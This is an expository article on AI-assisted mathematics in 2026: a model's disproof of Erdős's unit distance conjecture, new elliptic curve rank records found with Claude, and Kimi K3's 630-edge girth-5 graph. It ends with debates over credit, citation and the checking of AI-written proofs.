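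The resulting set has *n* points, where *n* is at most *e*^(*Bf*), and its points have on average at least *e*^(γ*f*/2) neighbours at distance 1. The constants *B* and γ do not depend on *f*. The number of unit distances is therefore at least

$$\tfrac12\,n\,e^{\gamma f/2}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,n^{1+\gamma/(2B)} .$$

The number of neighbours is now at least a fixed power of *n*, which is what Erdős thought impossible.

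#### Why suitable fields exist

The argument requires fields of ever higher degree in which the chosen primes always split completely. In many fields, the factors of a prime are ideals, which behave like numbers but may not correspond to any. Ideals fall into classes, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class comes from an actual number. With *h* classes, at least 2^(*tf*)/*h* of the combinations therefore give unit numbers, so *h* must grow more slowly than 2^(*tf*).

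It does if the field's discriminant, a measure of its complexity, grows no faster than exponentially with the degree. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of fields with this property, each field containing the one before. The tower's symmetries form a group with *d* generators and relations between them. If there are at most *d*²/4 relations, the group and the tower are both infinite.

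Making a prime split throughout the tower adds relations. Alon and colleagues give an example with 5 generators and at most 6 relations, including the one that makes the prime 101 split. Since 6 is less than 5²/4 = 6.25, this tower is infinite.

OpenAI's model used many primes. The number it could force to split grew with the square of the number of generators, while the loss from the ideal classes grew only slightly faster than the number of generators. With enough generators, the gain exceeded the loss.

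### How large the improvement is

The model's proof shows that some exponent above 1 works but does not calculate it. Alon and colleagues calculated a value of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ for their version of the proof, without trying to optimise it. Their construction raises the factors of 101 to a power of about 7.6 × 10¹⁷, the smallest that works. By their formula, roughly tripling that power would increase the excess over 1 to about 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

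Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, reached an exponent of 1.014 with a better choice of fields. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, gives the exponent as 1.014114 and notes that the upper bound is still 4/3. Others soon began tuning the exponent further. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, cites a MathOverflow discussion and two published sets of certificates from the first few weeks.

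Even an excess of 0.014 in the exponent makes little difference until *n* is very large, since *n*^0.014 reaches 2 only when *n* is about 3 × 10²¹. Going by the leading terms alone, Erdős's grid has more unit distances than Sawin's formula guarantees until *n* has roughly 10²¹ digits.

### What the model was given

According to OpenAI (2026), the model was a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. OpenAI tried it on a collection of Erdős problems. The prompt for this one, written by an AI, defined the problem, called for either a proof or a disproof of Erdős's bound, and stated that partial progress would not count. It did not hint at which answer was right or mention number fields.

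The model proved more than the prompt required. To refute the bound as stated, it only had to exceed *n*^(1+*C*/log log *n*) for every constant *C*, and an exponent that still tended to 1 could have been enough.

An automatic grading system rated the answer as very likely correct before any person studied it. OpenAI's researchers then examined it, rewrote it with AI help and sent a draft to outside mathematicians. The final paper reproduces the prompt and the model's original answer, which is a few pages long.

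### What nine mathematicians checked and added

Daniel Litt, who already knew about infinite towers of fields, writes that OpenAI asked him to check the proof and that he soon became convinced it was correct. Not all nine checked every step, and Timothy Gowers says he lacks the number theory background for a detailed assessment. But the nine together wrote out a complete proof, which takes only a few pages if the reader knows some graduate-level number theory. Victor Wang thinks a longer argument would have been harder to verify, because people might have been less willing to check the details.

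Will Sawin found the main simplification, which was to use a high power of a single prime instead of many primes once each. For each pair made up of a factor and its mirror image, *k* copies can be split between the two in *k* + 1 ways, so a large *k* provides enough unit numbers. The model's balancing of primes against generators turned out to be unnecessary.

Sawin also found serious obstacles to using the method for two related problems, the fewest different distances among *n* points in the plane and unit distances in three dimensions. In the first problem, a prime *q* that can double the number of unit vectors contributes only a factor of about 1 + 1/*q*, which is too little to offset the loss from using more complicated fields.

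He also explains why people might have missed the counterexample. The natural generalisation of Erdős's grid fixes one number field and uses more and more primes. This gives Erdős's bound again for every choice of field, so there is no sign that changing fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from a changing sequence of fields, but kept their degree bounded.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who studied OpenAI's proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one. But they had no particular reason to try. Gowers had thought a little about the problem without considering that the conjecture might be false. The model's pursuit of an unpopular answer therefore seems at least as important as its technical skill. Arul Shankar reports that most of its recorded reasoning consisted of attempts to build a counterexample.

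Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. Still, he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Thomas Bloom's answer to whether the result improves our understanding of discrete geometry is "a moderated yes". The result shows that deep number theory is more useful in the subject than people suspected, but it introduces no powerful geometric tools.

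### An infinite family compared with one record

A list of 594 points is enough to prove that the kissing number in dimension 11 is at least 594. Erdős's conjecture concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit, so no finite list of points could disprove it. The disproof needed a rule for making larger and larger sets, with an argument that covers all of them.

For cap sets, one good example is enough to improve the growth rate, because combining cap sets multiplies their sizes, but this doesn't work for unit distances. If we place a rotated copy of one point set at every point of another, choosing the rotation so that no points coincide, the sizes multiply but the average numbers of neighbours at unit distance only add. Repeating this with a single good set produces about *n* log *n* unit distances, which is fewer than Erdős's grid gives.

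A program search that scores finite sets by how many unit distances they have would probably have missed this construction, because simpler arrangements should score better at any size a computer can store. Such searches are useful for the separate question of how many unit distances small sets can have. *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026) describes one, and AI helped write its code.

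A short program can check a list of sphere centres, but checking the proof about unit distances takes readers who understand number theory, or a formal version that a computer can verify. Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* gives a formal statement of the theorem as a test problem.

### Elliptic curves: a faster search with an older technique

An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. Mathematicians look for its rational points, where *x* and *y* are both fractions. One is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at

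$$\left(\tfrac{129}{100},\ \tfrac{383}{1000}\right),$$

which is another rational point. Drawing lines through known points and reflecting the results produces infinitely many more. On this curve, all of them come from (3, 5), so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

| Rank at least | Date | Found by |
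|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2006 | Elkies |
| 29 | 2024 | Elkies and Klagsbrun |
| 30 | 20 August 2026 | Alpöge and Howell, with Claude |
| 31 | 23 August 2026 | Alpöge and Howell, with Claude |
| 32 | by 17 October 2026 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li |

Noam Elkies's technique starts with a K3 surface, a kind of curved surface that can be sliced into infinitely many elliptic curves. Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) explains how he and Zev Klagsbrun reached rank 29. They started with a surface whose slices nearly all have rank at least 17. They used a sieve to select promising slices, then searched those for additional points. On the record curve they found 12 more independent points.

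Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new records rely on this technique. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, used a version of Claude that was not publicly available. Bischoff (2026), in *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, calls their prompt relatively simple but notes that both knew the field well. She does not say which parts of the search Claude designed.

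People also made an important contribution after August. For many years Elkies's surface had been the only useful one for these searches, until Samuel Li, a microchip engineer and amateur number theorist, found several others. Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves. They have used AI to help find thousands with rank at least 30 or 31, but have found only three with rank at least 32. Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li found two of these, and a team at the University of Sydney found the other.

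As with kissing numbers, an explicit list proves the lower bound. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), a page by the mathematician Andrej Dujella, gives the equation of one curve and 32 points on it. Checking that the points satisfy the equation takes only exact arithmetic. To check that they are independent, one can compute a table much like a Gram matrix. Its determinant is nonzero exactly when no point depends on the others. The claim that the rank is exactly 32 assumes two unproved conjectures.

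Lewis Combes, a member of the Sydney team, told Quanta Magazine that he had half expected someone to publish a new record every week after August to advertise an unpublished method. The records stopped at 32, and he sees no sign that anyone can reach arbitrarily high ranks. AI made the existing search much more productive, but mathematicians are no closer to knowing whether ranks have a limit.

### One more edge

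In November 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found a graph with 124 vertices and 630 edges that contains no triangles and no cycles of length four. The previous record was 629 edges.

The task came from TCSExam, a set of 100 research tasks in theoretical computer science, according to the Chinese news article *姚期智杨植麟首次联手给 AI 出的博士级题目，Kimi 多画出了「关键一条边」* (Zheng Jiamei, 2026). Twenty of the tasks ask for an object such as a graph or a code. Each of these 20 has fixed conditions and a record to beat, and a program checks that the object is valid before comparing it with the record. The computer scientist Andrew Yao and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, were among the people behind the test, so Moonshot helped set the task that its own model solved, but this doesn't affect the validity of the graph.

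Checking the graph is easy because it has only 7,626 pairs of vertices. A joined pair must have no common neighbour, since that would form a triangle, and an unjoined pair can have at most one, since two would create a four-cycle.

The record of 629 edges was 15 months old, although the subheading of Zheng's article asks why mathematicians had waited so many years for one more edge. Zheng also writes that they considered 629 close to the limit. Goedgebeur, Jooken and colleagues (2025), in *Improved lower bounds on the maximum size of graphs with girth 5*, had raised the record from 611 to 629 with ordinary local search. Their program adds permitted edges until no more fit, deletes a few at random and tries again. It also adds or removes a vertex to turn good graphs into starting points for neighbouring sizes. It improved the bounds for 123 of the 125 sizes they targeted.

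The 18-edge gain owed a good deal to the choice of starting graphs. One of them was a known graph with 124 vertices, each with ten neighbours. It already has 620 edges, nine more than the listed record, but it came from work on a different problem. (Google DeepMind had also worked on this problem. Mehrabian, Anand and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Increasingly Large Extremal Graphs with AlphaZero and Tabu Search*, compared reinforcement learning with tabu search.)

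A simple argument shows how much room for improvement might remain. In a valid graph, each vertex two steps from a given vertex is reached through only one of its neighbours, and none is also a neighbour itself. The degrees (numbers of neighbours) of a vertex's neighbours therefore add up to at most 123. Summing over all 124 vertices shows that the average squared degree is also at most 123. The average degree is then at most √123, or about 11.09, so the graph has at most 687 edges.

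Zheng also asks whether one extra edge is a breakthrough or a lucky result of brute force. The graph is a valid new record either way, but one extra edge at one size is weak evidence that Kimi searches better than the 2025 program, which improved the record at almost every size it tried.

### Credit, disclosure and checking

Wood objects that OpenAI's paper on unit distances did not properly cite closely related earlier ideas. She writes that if a person failed to cite such work, mathematicians would assume the person didn't know about it. That assumption makes less sense for a model that is in some sense familiar with all of it.

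OpenAI's published paper describes its construction of the fields as a special case of a method by Farshid Hajir and Christian Maire, and it cites their later work with Ravi Ramakrishna. People added the references after the model had finished. The model's original answer names classical theorems but not these papers.

Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna expected an AI company to use their freely available work for headline results, perhaps with large financial consequences, and citing their work can't solve that problem.

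The dispute over credit continued in August, when OpenAI announced ten more results. Besides Stephen Miller's complaint about sphere packing, Scientific American reports an objection from Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge. His objection concerns a result that answered an old question about whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a certain way. OpenAI first said in a press release that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade, but the key step in this one combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI later corrected the wording. Fournier-Facio accepts that the company's mathematicians tried to give proper credit in the paper and blames the company's publicity.

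Authorship is just as unsettled. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that the unit distance paper lists OpenAI as its author. For the elliptic curve of rank at least 31, Dujella's page *Rank ≥ 31* (2026) credits only Alpöge and Howell, while MathWorld notes that a public leaderboard also lists Claude. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* marks the problem of reaching rank 30 as solved by AI. The three elliptic curve sources describe the same work, so a count of AI discoveries depends partly on who compiles it.

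Wood points out that a published success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI partly addressed this by publishing its models' success rates on the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation, along with a shortened record of the original model's reasoning. But OpenAI chose this problem from a larger collection and did not report in its announcement how the model did on the rest. Alpöge and Howell first announced their curves from an anonymous account, so readers did not initially know that an Anthropic employee was involved.

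Wood also expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one, and she thinks mathematicians are not prepared for this. The unit distance proof had nine prominent readers, which few papers can count on. Scientific American reports that journal editors are already receiving more AI-written proofs than they can vet.

Formal proofs, such as those OpenAI supplied with its August results, can remove much of the work of checking a result, provided the formal statement matches the original problem. Zheng gives the example of a theorem about graphs of every size whose formal version accidentally includes a size limit. A proof checker would accept a correct proof of the narrower statement, so TCSExam has a separate AI agent review the definitions and conditions of each task.
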